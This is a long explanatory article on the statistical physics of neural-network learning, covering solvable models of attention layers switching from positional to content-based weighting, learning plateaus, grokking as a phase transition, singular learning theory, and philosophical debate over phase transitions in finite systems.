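The student has the same architecture as the teacher and knows the distribution of the teacher's weights, but real tasks do not come from a random network of known form. Matching the student to the teacher gives the lowest error any method could reach on such data, and a student with wrong assumptions might have different transitions. Barbier and colleagues expect that their method can handle a teacher with another architecture, but leave this to future work.

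Most of the inputs are independent random numbers. The theory also covers correlated inputs, provided the activation function has no quadratic term, and these correlations lower the best achievable error. The group tested this on 60,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 12 by 12 pixels. The theory matched the measured error well except at low loads, where a few very strong correlations in the images probably caused the difference. A random teacher network still supplied the answers, so the student was not learning to recognize digits.

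The calculation relies on the replica method and on further unproven steps. Barbier and colleagues are confident that it is exact when the activation function has no linear or quadratic term. For one hidden layer, they conjecture that it is exact whenever the quadratic term is absent. Otherwise, the calculation replaces a complicated distribution of matrices with a simpler one, which may introduce an error.

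That step can be checked when the activation function squares its input and the hidden weights follow a bell curve. Specialization is then impossible, because a rotation of the weights can leave the output unchanged. Yet the formula seems to predict specialization when the hidden layer is narrower than the input. Its free energy is within about 1 per cent of the rigorous value, and the authors can't rule out that numerical errors cause the discrepancy. The simulations agree well with the theory in the other cases, but this one shows that a nearly correct free energy does not guarantee the correct phase.

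Barbier and colleagues hope that some of their findings carry over to large language models, which are built partly from networks of this type. They note that the most compute-efficient way to train such models increases the number of weights and the amount of text in equal proportion, which is similar to keeping n/d² fixed. This similarity concerns only the amount of data. Language models learn from structured text by gradient descent, and the theory does not cover the training process. Foffano reports that the group next plans to find out whether practical training methods can reach the best performance the theory allows.

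## The switch from word position to word content in a solvable attention layer

The other main component of a language model is the attention layer, which combines information from different places in a text. The model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of d numbers. An attention layer replaces each token's list with a weighted average of all the tokens' lists. To set the weights, it computes a "query" and a "key" for every token. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more the second token counts in the first one's average. A function called softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. This calculation doesn't depend on word order, so networks usually add to each token's list a positional encoding, which is a different fixed list of numbers for each position. The weights can then depend on where the tokens are, on what they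 are, or on both.

In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (2024), Cui, Behrens and colleagues analysed a small attention layer whose best solution switches abruptly from using word position to using word content as the number of training examples grows.

### A teacher that mixes two patterns

The student is a single attention layer with one adjustable vector Q of d weights. Queries and keys share this vector, and each is a single number, whereas practical networks train separate and much larger sets of weights for the two. The token x_i at position i, with positional encoding p_i, gets the score

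h_i = (x_i + p_i)·Q/√d,

and token j's weight in token i's average is proportional to e^(h_i h_j). Every sentence has two tokens, each a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve. The encoding for the second position is the negative of the encoding for the first.

The teacher averages the same two tokens using the weights

(1 − ω) × content pattern + ω × fixed pattern.

The content pattern uses the student's formula, but with the teacher's own vector Q* and no positional encodings. In the fixed pattern, each token's average gives a weight of 0.6 to the token itself and 0.4 to the other token, whatever the tokens are. The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the task depends on position. The table shows how the scores determine the weights.

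| Scores of tokens 1 and 2 | Weight of token 1 in its own average | Weight of token 2 in its own average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and −0.45, set by position | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 and −0.5, set by content | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| −0.5 and 1.0, same tokens in reverse order | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, another pair of tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the student's scores depend only on position, it uses the first row's weights for every sentence, and these match the fixed pattern exactly. If they depend only on content, the weights change from sentence to sentence, and when two tokens swap places, their weights move with them. For the sentence in the second row, a teacher with ω = 0.3 gives the first token a weight of 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.60 ≈ 0.75. The student has only one set of scores, so it can't reproduce such a mixture for all sentences.

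### Two minima that exchange rank

Two order parameters describe the student. The first, m, is the overlap between its weights Q and the positional encoding, and the second, θ, is the overlap between Q and the teacher's weights Q*. The control parameter is the load α = n/d, where n is the number of training sentences. Q has d weights, so α is again the number of examples per weight.

Training minimizes the squared difference from the teacher's output, plus a penalty on large weights. In the limit where n and d grow together, Cui and colleagues found two important minima of this loss. The positional minimum has m > 0 and θ = 0, while the content minimum, which they call semantic, has m = 0 and θ > 0. They found no other solution with a lower loss.

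For a wide range of ω, the positional minimum is lower than the content minimum until α reaches a threshold α_c, beyond which the content minimum is lower. At the threshold, the best student's m drops to zero, θ jumps from zero, and the test error falls noticeably. The threshold generally rises with ω, because a larger ω makes the content pattern a smaller part of the teacher's output and harder to detect.

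Position has the advantage when data are scarce because the encodings are the same in every sentence and the fixed pattern involves only a few numbers. The vector Q* has d unknown components, and estimating its direction takes a number of examples proportional to d.

In this calculation the training loss equals the free energy at zero temperature, so the transition is first-order. The result is not fully rigorous, because one derivation assumes that a message-passing algorithm converges and the other uses the replica method.

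### What a fixed pattern can achieve

To measure the benefit of using content, Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a linear model that uses the same averaging weights for every sentence. For two tokens, this model has only four adjustable numbers. When n grows in proportion to d, it has far more data than it needs, and it learns the average of the teacher's weights over all sentences. Its remaining error comes from variation in the content pattern between sentences and does not fall as α increases. This error is proportional to (1 − ω)², so it is about half as large at ω = 0.3 as at ω = 0.

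In the main example, with ω = 0.3, the attention layer does worse than this linear model below α_c, probably because its scores still depend partly on the random tokens, which disturbs the positional pattern. The attention layer does better only above a second threshold, α_l, which was at or above α_c in every setting tested. The extra flexibility of attention therefore helped only after the content minimum had taken over, and sometimes not immediately.

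### Simulations and the choice of starting point

Cui and colleagues tested the predictions with gradient descent at d = 1,000, averaging each measurement over 24 random instances. The overlaps, the test error and the difference in loss between the two minima agreed well with the theory. They also trained networks of ten sizes from d = 10 to d = 500 at a fixed load of 1.5. As d increased, the measured overlaps clustered more tightly around separate values for the two minima.

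These runs started at either the positional encoding or the teacher's weights. They confirm where the minima lie and which is lower, but they don't show that ordinary training switches from one to the other at α_c. When the group started from random weights at a load of 2 and used the Adam optimizer, runs with d = 100 could end in either minimum. Runs in larger networks reached the content minimum less often than the positional one, and many reached neither.

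In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) analyzed training from a random start in a closely related model. Each training step uses a new sentence, so data is unlimited, and the control parameter is ω instead of α. Both overlaps start at around 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Leaving this uninformative state takes on the order of d log d sentences, which is most of the training. The student then moves quickly to one of the minima. For some teachers, this is the positional minimum even though the content minimum is lower.

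Arnaboldi and colleagues predicted that, with a fixed pattern of weights 0.88 and 0.12, training would switch from content to position at ω ≈ 0.64. In 64 runs at each value of ω, with d = 1,000, the share that reached the content minimum changed close to that point. The change was sharper at larger d, and they expect it to become a step as d goes to infinity. The outcome of training can therefore have a sharp transition at a different ω from the one where the two minima have equal loss.

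### What "semantic" means here

In this work, "semantic" means only that the averaging weights depend on the contents of the tokens. The tokens are random lists of numbers that do not stand for words, and the teacher's content pattern uses only each token's score along Q*, which is a single number. A student that finds Q* has estimated a direction, and the experiment does not test whether a network understands sentences.

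Cui and colleagues did not train a language model or measure comprehension, which some accounts overlook. ScienceBlog reported that networks like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini "suddenly switch to meaning-based comprehension" once they have processed enough data. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), a theoretical paper on language models, presents Cui and colleagues' result as a description of how in-context understanding suddenly emerges in these models.

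They did study one task with a recognizable alphabet, in which a small transformer (a network built around attention) counts how often each letter occurs in a sequence. For A B B C A B, the correct output is 2 3 3 1 2 3. They produced two solutions by first training with either the positional or the content information switched off. When they restored the missing weights and continued training, the solutions hardly changed. In one solution, attention puts extra weight on identical letters. In the other, the attention weights barely depend on the letters, and a later layer does the counting. Both solutions are nearly 100 per cent accurate, so a network whose attention weights depend on position can still solve a task that is entirely about content.

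The transition still occurs after some changes to the layer. In further simulations, again started near the known solutions, the transition moved to higher loads when the two tokens were correlated or when queries and keys had separate weights. Adding an adjustable transformation of the tokens before averaging made little difference.

The theory is harder to extend to real language models than to such variants. Cui and colleagues write that real-world models "do not lend themselves to a tractable definition of a high-dimensional limit", and a theorist needs such a limit to identify a phase transition. In their model, d and n grow in a fixed ratio while the sentence length and the task stay the same. Language models have no comparable rule for how width, depth, vocabulary and training text should grow together, so the theory gives no threshold to look for.

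### More layers and wider attention

*Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removed some of the simplifications by solving a network of two attention layers that learns from a teacher of the same form. With fewer than about 0.14d example sentences, where d is the token dimension, message passing learns neither layer. Above that threshold it starts to recover the second layer, and above about 0.79d it also starts to recover the first. For d = 1,000, the thresholds are about 140 and 790 sentences. Starting the algorithm with strong hints about the teacher did not improve the final result, which suggests that this problem has no hard phase.

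With three attention layers, the last layer is again learned first, and the other two appear to share a threshold. The fully connected networks with two hidden layers learned their layers in the opposite order. Gradient descent on the teacher's data also learned the second attention layer first. When Troiani and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify real questions by answer type, it also learned one layer after the other, but its first attention layer settled before its second. That experiment tracked learning over training time with a fixed amount of data, so it didn't test for thresholds in the number of examples.

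*Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025) addresses another restriction by using queries and keys whose size per token grows in proportion to d. Its theory also covers several layers and tokens. Papageorgiou reports in *How AIs understand words* that bilinear sequence regression, a related solvable model for long sequences, also has sharp thresholds at which learning becomes effective.

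### How softmax changes the transition

In 2026, Lavie and colleagues solved a small network that learns to copy the preceding token, the first of the two steps an induction head performs. The correct attention pattern depends only on position, so the two competing solutions are averaging all tokens equally and selecting the previous one. With softmax, the network jumps from equal averaging to copying at about 300 training sequences in the main example. The two solutions are separate minima of the free energy, and the transition is first-order.

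Without softmax, the attention weights need not add up to 1, and at first the attention layer contributes nothing. A continuous transition then leads to equal averaging, followed by a smooth crossover to copying. Flipping the sign of all attention weights leaves the free energy unchanged, and the transition breaks this symmetry by selecting one sign. No symmetry remains to be broken, so copying can develop without a second transition.

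Experiments with Adam agreed with both predictions. With softmax, every run reached the lowest minimum, unlike runs from random starts in the position-and-content model. The theory assumes very wide networks and strong regularization, and it covers only the copying step, not a complete induction head.

### Several heads and a real language model

Practical attention layers contain several heads, each with its own queries and keys. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, solved a layer whose task is to find the one token in a sequence that carries a signal. In one version, part of the signal is the same in every sequence, and another part changes sign at random. Two identical heads can use the constant part, but they must specialize, one for each sign, to use the part that changes.

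The heads begin to specialize at a critical load, through a continuous transition. If the penalty on large weights is weak, they can start to differ at a lower load, but only by fitting accidental features of the training set. They learn nothing more about the signal this way, so different attention patterns alone are not evidence of useful specialization. When the signal has several parts of unequal strength, the heads learn them from strongest to weakest, with a separate transition for each. Gradient-based training from random starts reached the predicted solutions.

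Catteau and colleagues also looked for a similar change in BERT-Small, a small language model that learns to fill in missing words. They trained it from scratch on different numbers of text sequences from books and Wikipedia, with five runs per dataset size. For each model, they measured how often its best attention head linked a word to the word it depends on grammatically. This score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the model's error changed abruptly in the same range. Results also varied more between runs there, as one would expect near a continuous transition.

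This experiment is closer to the theory than most observations of language models because it varied the amount of data instead of following one training run. But it used only one model size, and Catteau and colleagues acknowledge that finite experiments cannot establish a phase transition by themselves. They still regard the results as strong support for one, and propose repeating the measurements across model sizes to find the appropriate scale for the amount of data.

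## Sudden improvement during training

Most reports of sudden gains in neural networks come from a single training run, in which the error stays level for thousands of steps and then drops. The transitions described so far are instead changes in the most probable student as the load varies, assuming that training has settled at each load.

Training time is not a control parameter like temperature or load, because an experimenter cannot hold it fixed while the system settles. A drop in error during training may be a late escape from a metastable state, like the freezing of supercooled water, with no change in which state is favoured. It may also be unrelated to competing equilibrium states.

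The amount of data and the training time are easiest to confuse in online learning, where they increase together because every training step uses a new example. Kinzel notes that online learning usually has no underlying energy function or partition function. Physicists therefore follow the order parameters from step to step instead of minimizing a free energy.

### Why the error levels off

The standard model is a soft committee machine with an S-shaped activation function, in which training adjusts only the weights between the inputs and the hidden units. In the 1990s, Saad and Solla (in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*) and Biehl with several co-authors worked out how such a student network learns from a teacher network of the same kind.

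Two sets of order parameters describe the student: the overlap R_in between student unit i and teacher unit n, and the overlap Q_ik between student units i and k. Let x_i and y_n be the weighted sums that enter these units for a given example. Let δ_i be the student's error on that example, multiplied by the slope of unit i's activation function. A gradient step with learning rate η then changes R_in by ηδ_i y_n/N, where N is the number of inputs. In a large network very many examples pass before R_in changes noticeably, so their random contributions average out. With time t measured as the number of examples divided by N, the result is

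dR_in/dt = η⟨δ_i y_n⟩,

dQ_ik/dt = η⟨δ_i x_k + δ_k x_i⟩ + η²⟨δ_i δ_k⟩,

where the brackets are averages over random inputs. These averages depend only on the R's and Q's themselves, so a computer can solve the equations without simulating any individual weights. For three hidden units in each network there are 15 order parameters: nine R's and six different Q's. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, state that the method becomes exact as the number of inputs grows.

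In a typical solution, the error falls quickly, then hardly changes during a long plateau, and finally drops towards zero. During the plateau, all student units have nearly the same overlap with every teacher unit, as in the unspecialized committees described earlier. Two student units with identical weights would always receive identical updates, so an exactly symmetric student could never specialize. Kinzel describes the plateau as the neighbourhood of a fixed point, a set of values at which the order parameters stop changing. This fixed point is a saddle, which attracts the student strongly from almost every direction but repels it weakly along one or a few.

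### How long the escape takes

Let Δ again be the extra overlap of each student unit with its own teacher unit. Close to the saddle, Δ is so small that only the term proportional to it matters, and the equations reduce to

dΔ/dt = λΔ, with the solution Δ(t) = Δ₀ e^(λt).

The rate λ measures how strongly the saddle repels the student, and Δ₀ is the small accidental asymmetry at the start. Δ becomes large enough to affect the error after a time of about

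(1/λ) ln(1/Δ₀).

An asymmetry that grows exponentially from a tiny value is too small to notice for most of this time. If it starts at one millionth and doubles at regular intervals, it needs about 20 doublings to reach 1, and after 15 it is still only 0.03. To cover the whole drop, the illustrative equation dΔ/dt = λΔ(1 − Δ) adds a simple limit to the growth. It gives the following times, in units of 1/λ.

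| Initial asymmetry Δ₀ | Time until Δ = 0.5 | Time from Δ = 0.1 to Δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 4.4 |

The drop in the training curve always takes the same time, but it looks steeper on a plot that includes a longer wait before it. One smooth equation for one variable can produce this drop without competing free-energy minima, a barrier or a thermodynamic limit, so a sudden drop is not by itself evidence of a phase transition.

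The initial asymmetry depends on the size of the network. Randomly chosen student weights have accidental overlaps with the teacher of about σ/√N, where σ is the typical size of the initial weights. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, use a corresponding formula that Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler derived heuristically in 1996:

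plateau length ≈ (1/λ)[D + ln(1/σ) + ½ ln N],

where D is a constant of order one. With σ = 0.01, increasing N from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the sum of the two logarithms from 8.1 to 11.5. The plateau becomes at most about 40 per cent longer in units of t, and the number of examples it takes grows like N ln N. The attention layer that Arnaboldi and colleagues analysed needed on the order of d log d sentences for the same reason. In the metastable state of the ±1 perceptron, by contrast, the wait grows exponentially with the number of weights.

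### Plateaus depend on the data and the algorithm

For a committee with M hidden units and learning rate η, Worschech and Rosenow find that the time scale for escaping the plateau, 1/λ, is proportional to M²/(ηL) when M and L are large. L is the number of distinct variances along the data's principal directions. Doubling the number of hidden units makes the escape about four times slower, and doubling the learning rate makes it twice as fast. Most earlier theory assumed inputs with equal variance in all directions, so that L = 1. Worschech and Rosenow instead used variances that fall off as a power law, as they often do in real data. In their example with two hidden units, the plateau shrank as L increased and eventually disappeared. Long plateaus may therefore be partly due to using inputs with equal variance in all directions.

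A student with more hidden units than its teacher also stays on the plateau longer. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) finds that the plateau's length is proportional to the number of student units, while its height stays the same. The model's outputs are normalized in a way that effectively divides the learning rate by the number of units.

Changing the training method can shorten or remove the plateau. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada compared ordinary gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly a change in the weights affects the output. The more alike the teacher's units were, the longer ordinary gradient descent took to break the symmetry. Natural gradient descent had no plateau in the limit of a low learning rate. *Functional Optimisation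 of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* reports far shorter plateaus with an update rule that improves the student as much as possible at each step. This rule amplifies the random differences between hidden units.

Plateaus are still related to equilibrium phases. In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik solved a large soft committee that learns from a fixed training set and found a first-order transition to specialization, as in the large committees with yes-or-no units. They then trained a network with 150 inputs and 10 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent on 7,500 examples, or five per weight. At learning rates below about 2, the training and generalization errors on the plateaus agreed well with those of the two equilibrium states. But they warn that the location of the transition does not carry over to gradient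 descent, because a state's stability depends on the training method.

### Grokking as an equilibrium transition

Grokking is the most discussed case of sudden improvement during training. A network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then learns to generalize. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The gap between training and test performance distinguishes grokking from an ordinary plateau.

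Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, relate grokking to a phase transition in the strict sense. In their main model, the teacher's output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus a cubic function of that sum. The student has N hidden units with an S-shaped activation function. It is trained by gradient descent with added noise and a penalty on large weights until it reaches equilibrium.

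The order parameter is Φ, the overlap of a single hidden unit with the teacher's weights. A unit has the value Φ with a probability proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where

S(Φ) = Φ²/(2σ_w²) − u × gain(Φ).

The first term is the cost of moving the weights away from zero, and σ_w sets how large they normally are. The gain measures how much a unit with that overlap would help to explain what the network still gets wrong. The control parameter is

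u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, σ² is the strength of the noise, and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. Doubling the number of examples or halving σ² multiplies u by four. Halving the width N doubles it if the other quantities stay the same, so the transition can come about without any new data.

At small u, the function S is lowest at Φ = 0, and the hidden units fluctuate around that value. They fit the linear part of the teacher well but hardly any of the cubic part. For the cubic term strength that Rubin and colleagues used, two more minima near Φ = +1 and Φ = −1 become as low as the one at Φ = 0 when u ≈ 30.2. A unit at either of these minima is aligned with the teacher.

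The units now switch in stages, rather than all together as in a simple first-order transition, because each unit that aligns reduces the remaining error and so reduces the benefit of aligning the others. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing vapour in a closed container. The first droplets lower the pressure, which stops the rest of the vapour from condensing, so liquid and vapour coexist over a range of volumes. In the network's mixed phase, only some units are aligned, and their share adjusts so that the minima stay level with each other. Once u is large enough, all units are aligned.

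To test the theory, they trained 200 networks at each setting. The basic version had 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. For these values, u reaches 30.2 at a noise strength of σ² = 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic part around that point. The change became sharper as they scaled up the model, and the measured distribution of overlaps developed the predicted extra minima. An infinitely wide network of the standard kind would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part, because it would have to learn the cubic coefficients separately. The finite network can find the teacher's direction from the linear part and use it to learn the cubic part.

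Rubin and colleagues applied the same method to modular addition, where each hidden unit that switches takes on a wave-shaped pattern of weights. They solved the equations for addition modulo 401 with 1,000 hidden units and found a mixed phase between σ² = 0.227 and σ² = 0.175, over which the error falls by about 30 per cent. To keep the mathematics manageable, they added an unusual penalty on large weights, but they report qualitatively similar results with a more natural one.

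The theory does not describe the delay between low training error and low test error that characterizes grokking. It assumes so much data that the two errors coincide, and its modular-addition version trains on every possible sum, leaving none for testing. Rubin and colleagues therefore studied the delay only in simulations. They trained networks with 2,800, 1,400 and 700 hidden units on 600 examples for seven million passes through the data. The 700-unit network was well into the mixed phase, and its test error stayed high for a long time before dropping sharply. These runs show that a network past the transition can grok, but not that the transition determines when it does. Rubin and colleagues call first-order transitions a potential mechanism for grokking.

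Other explanations put less weight on equilibrium. Rubin and colleagues describe a proposal by Vikrant Varma and co-authors that the generalizing solution is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Zhang and colleagues dispute that an entropy barrier causes the delay. They found no such barrier and propose that the delay comes from a slow relaxation like that of a glass.

### Escape driven by noise

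Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, address the delay directly. They propose that the network sits in a metastable state until the randomness of training carries it over a barrier. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of B examples, so each step contains an error that acts like heat. The effective temperature is proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate. The time τ to cross a barrier of height ΔE then follows the Arrhenius law, which also describes the speed of many chemical reactions:

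ln τ = constant + ΔE/T, with T proportional to η/B.

The logarithm of the escape time should therefore increase in a straight line with B/η.

Their test case is a linear network with three layers of weights, which learns two features of different strength. A penalty of strength β keeps the weights small. If s is the strength with which the network has learned a feature and a is its strength in the data, that feature contributes

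½(s − a)² + (3/2)β s^(2/3)

to the loss. Near s = 0 the penalty rises more steeply than the error falls, so having learned nothing is always a local minimum. The second minimum, where the network has learned the feature, exists only if β is small enough. With just two layers of weights the penalty is proportional to s and the barrier disappears.

Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped networks by first training them with a penalty strong enough to erase one or both features, then lowering the penalty to β = 0.32 and continuing training.

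| Starting point | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 passes through the data |
| Trapped with one feature | About 5,500 passes |
| Trapped with no features | More than 10,000 passes, in two stages |

In a separate experiment, they measured escape times at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991).

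This agreement supports escape over a barrier, but the evidence has gaps. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the experiment tested the predicted ratio only by varying the learning rate. Even without a barrier, reducing the learning rate over this range would slow any movement by a factor of ten. The measured slope corresponds to a barrier of 0.15, whereas Ersoy and Wiesner calculate a height of 0.003. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. In their formula, however, the term for those directions is multiplied by the temperature, T. Dividing by T cancels that factor, so the term shifts the line without changing its slope.

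The calculated height is doubtful too. With β = 0.32 and a = 0.8 for the weaker feature, the loss formula above gives a barrier of about 0.028. It also gives a higher loss after the network has learned the feature (0.340) than before (0.320). Ersoy and Wiesner say the loss is lower after learning, and one of their captions gives β as 0.03 instead of 0.32. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the observed delays, but it is not yet clear from the calculations which barrier the networks crossed.

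Grokking ordinarily starts from random weights, but in this experiment the networks with random weights learned almost at once. To explain grokking in general, the theory would have to show how training leads such a network into the trap. Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced a gap between training and test error by training a trapped network on only 25 examples. The network stayed on a plateau for about 1,500 passes before its test error fell sharply towards its training error. But a linear network cannot memorize these noisy examples, so its training error never reached zero. The training error also fell further during the escape, whereas in typical grokking the network already fits its training examples before its test error falls.

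### The most probable solution and the path of training

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the distinction between data and time explicit. It applies to models such as neural networks, in which many weight settings produce the same function. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of transition. In a Bayesian transition, the most probable kind of solution given the data changes as the number of examples n grows. A dynamical transition happens during one training run, when the network moves from the neighbourhood of one solution to that of another.

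For each kind of solution the theory gives an approximate free energy,

F ≈ nL + C ln n + constant.

L is the average loss per example, and C, the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights must be set. The probability of the solution is proportional to e^(−F), which includes a factor of n^(−C), so a higher C makes the solution less probable. With few examples, a simple solution can be more probable than a more accurate one despite its higher loss. As the number of examples grows, the term nL dominates, and the more accurate solution becomes more probable even though its weights must be set more precisely.

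Chen and colleagues tested this in a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to restore them. Only one input is active at a time. Each input's two weights define an arrow in a plane, and in the main solutions the arrow tips form regular polygons. The network represents five of the inputs when the polygon is a pentagon and all six when it is a hexagon.

| Solution | Loss L | Learning coefficient C |
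|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon fixes three more numbers than the pentagon, and each adds one half to C. The constants differ by 2.75 because the hexagon needs larger weights, which are less probable before any data arrive. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055 n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. Chen and colleagues then sampled weights according to their probability, using ten datasets for each n, and saw the hexagon overtake the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. This agreement is good for a formula that is strictly valid only for large n. The change is not abrupt, however. By the same formula, the odds go from ten to one for the pentagon to ten to one for the hexagon between about 470 and 730 examples.

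Chen and colleagues also trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting some near four-sided solutions and 400 others at weights sampled for a dataset of 100 examples. The loss plateaued at the values of the known polygon solutions and dropped suddenly between them. Some runs went from a four-sided solution to the pentagon, but none went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon with 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that the transition may just be very rare.

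A Bayesian transition can therefore occur without a dynamical one. Conversely, Chen and colleagues propose that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Training moves to solutions with lower loss, so the hypothesis mainly requires C to rise at each transition. If C and the constant fell along with the loss, the second solution would be more probable at every n, and adding data would never cause a Bayesian transition. The estimated C did rise in every transition they observed. The analysis was inconclusive for two of the earliest transitions, because the predicted changes occur at such small n that the formula is unreliable. The support comes from one small network, and the hypothesis concerns the order of the transitions, not their timing.

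### Telling the explanations apart

Waiting at a saddle and waiting behind a barrier can produce the same training curve, but they respond differently to changes in the experiment.

| Change | Escape from a saddle | Escape over a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the learning rate | The wait doubles | The factor e^(ΔE/T) is squared |
| Start ten times closer to the fixed point or minimum | The wait grows by 2.3/λ | Little effect |
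| Repeat with different random batches | Similar waits if the noise is weak | Widely scattered waits, with a spread about as large as their mean |
| Enlarge the network | The wait grows with ln N | The wait grows exponentially if the barrier grows with N |

Changing the learning rate is the clearest way to test whether a barrier or a saddle causes the delay. If a barrier lengthens the wait by a factor of 100, halving the learning rate raises that factor to 10,000, while the wait at a saddle only doubles. Doubling the batch size should have the same effect on the barrier factor, but it should hardly change the number of steps a student spends at a saddle when the learning rate is small. Ersoy and Wiesner point out that researchers could run such tests on existing grokking tasks. They also predict longer delays in deeper networks and up to one stage of grokking for each feature.

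The theory of Rubin and colleagues predicts whether hidden units align with the teacher, and whether aligned and unaligned units coexist, once a network of a given width has finished training at a given noise level. Less noise favours alignment in their theory, whereas in Ersoy and Wiesner's account it delays grokking. These effects can both be true of the same network, since noise can affect both which state is favoured and how quickly training reaches it. If they are, too much noise would prevent grokking, and too little would delay it beyond any practical training run.

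## How a finite network can have a phase transition, and how to test for one

The networks in the grokking experiments have at most a few thousand hidden units. By the strict definition, none of them can have a phase transition, because the free energy of a finite system is always smooth. The same argument would rule out a phase transition in a kettle of boiling water, which is also a finite system. Philosophers of physics have debated this puzzle for more than two decades, and their answers help to settle what someone would have to show to claim that a network has a phase transition.

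### Kettles are finite too

Callender (2001), in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously*, presented the puzzle as four statements that all look true but contradict one another:

1. Real systems contain a finite number of particles.
2. Real systems have phase transitions.
3. A phase transition occurs when the partition function has a singularity, such as a jump or a corner.
4. Statistical mechanics describes phase transitions through the partition function.

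Some writers, including the chemist Ilya Prigogine, gave up the last statement and concluded that phase transitions are emergent, meaning that the mechanics of a finite number of particles cannot account for them. Callender suspects that most physicists would reply that an infinite system is a good approximation to a large one. He accepts this as practical advice but points out that the contradiction remains, because one can still prove mathematically that the water in the kettle has no phase transition if it consists of finitely many molecules.

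Callender rejects the third statement instead. Thermodynamics, which describes matter without mentioning particles, represents boiling as a singularity, but statistical mechanics doesn't have to. On this view, the free energy of the water is smooth but bends extremely sharply at 100 °C. Callender admits that nobody can solve the equations for a real kettle to prove this. The evidence is indirect and comes partly from computer simulations, which are always finite and show rounded versions of the expected jumps.

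Batterman (2004) defends the infinite limit in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*. Batterman regards a phase transition as a real discontinuity in the world, like when a drop breaks away from a tap and one body of water becomes two. Batterman argues that describing a discontinuity faithfully requires mathematics that contains discontinuities, which statistical mechanics has only in the thermodynamic limit. A steep curve is not enough, because "Smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear."

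Batterman is mainly concerned with critical points, where fluctuations extend across the whole system and the simplest theories give wrong numbers. Mean-field theory, for example, predicts that a magnet's magnetization grows as the power 0.5 of the distance from the critical temperature, while experiments give about 0.325. Batterman allows that at first-order transitions a finite system may approximate a singularity in a clear sense. The jumps of the ±1 perceptron and the large committee machine are first-order, so the disagreement applies less to them.

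Other physicists have looked for definitions that apply directly to finite systems. Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, describe two. One uses a plot of temperature against energy for an isolated system. Temperature normally rises as energy is added, but in a small system at a first-order transition the curve can bend back, so that adding energy temporarily lowers the temperature. The other definition uses the complex values of temperature at which the partition function is zero. In a finite system these zeros never lie on the real axis, where physical temperatures are. A transition occurs if they line up at right angles to that axis and their density grows in proportion to the number of particles. Such definitions are useful for clusters of sodium atoms, which seem to melt although they are far too small for the thermodynamic limit to make sense.

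Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, keep the infinite system as a reference point but place the transition in the finite one. They say a large system has an incipient singularity where some quantity, such as a magnet's response to a weak field, has a peak that grows without limit and moves towards a fixed temperature as the system gets larger. Testing for an incipient singularity therefore requires measurements at several sizes.

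Lavis and colleagues also require the system to be large. The philosopher Paul Mainwood had proposed that a finite system has a phase transition whenever its infinite counterpart has one at the same temperature. By that rule, four spins at the corners of a square would have a transition at the critical temperature of the infinite lattice, which Lavis and colleagues think would "bring chaos to discussions of critical phenomena". Mainwood was more worried that people choose how to take the limit, and that a different choice could change whether the system counts as having a transition. The natural choice for a magnet is to add more of the same atoms, but there is no such obvious choice for a neural network.

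### What a test needs

Callender, Batterman, and Lavis and colleagues agree that water boils in a real kettle, which is a finite system, but they disagree about which mathematics describes the boiling. Being finite therefore doesn't rule out a phase transition in a neural network either. To test for one, a researcher has to define a sequence of growing systems, a control parameter that can vary separately from size, and an order parameter.

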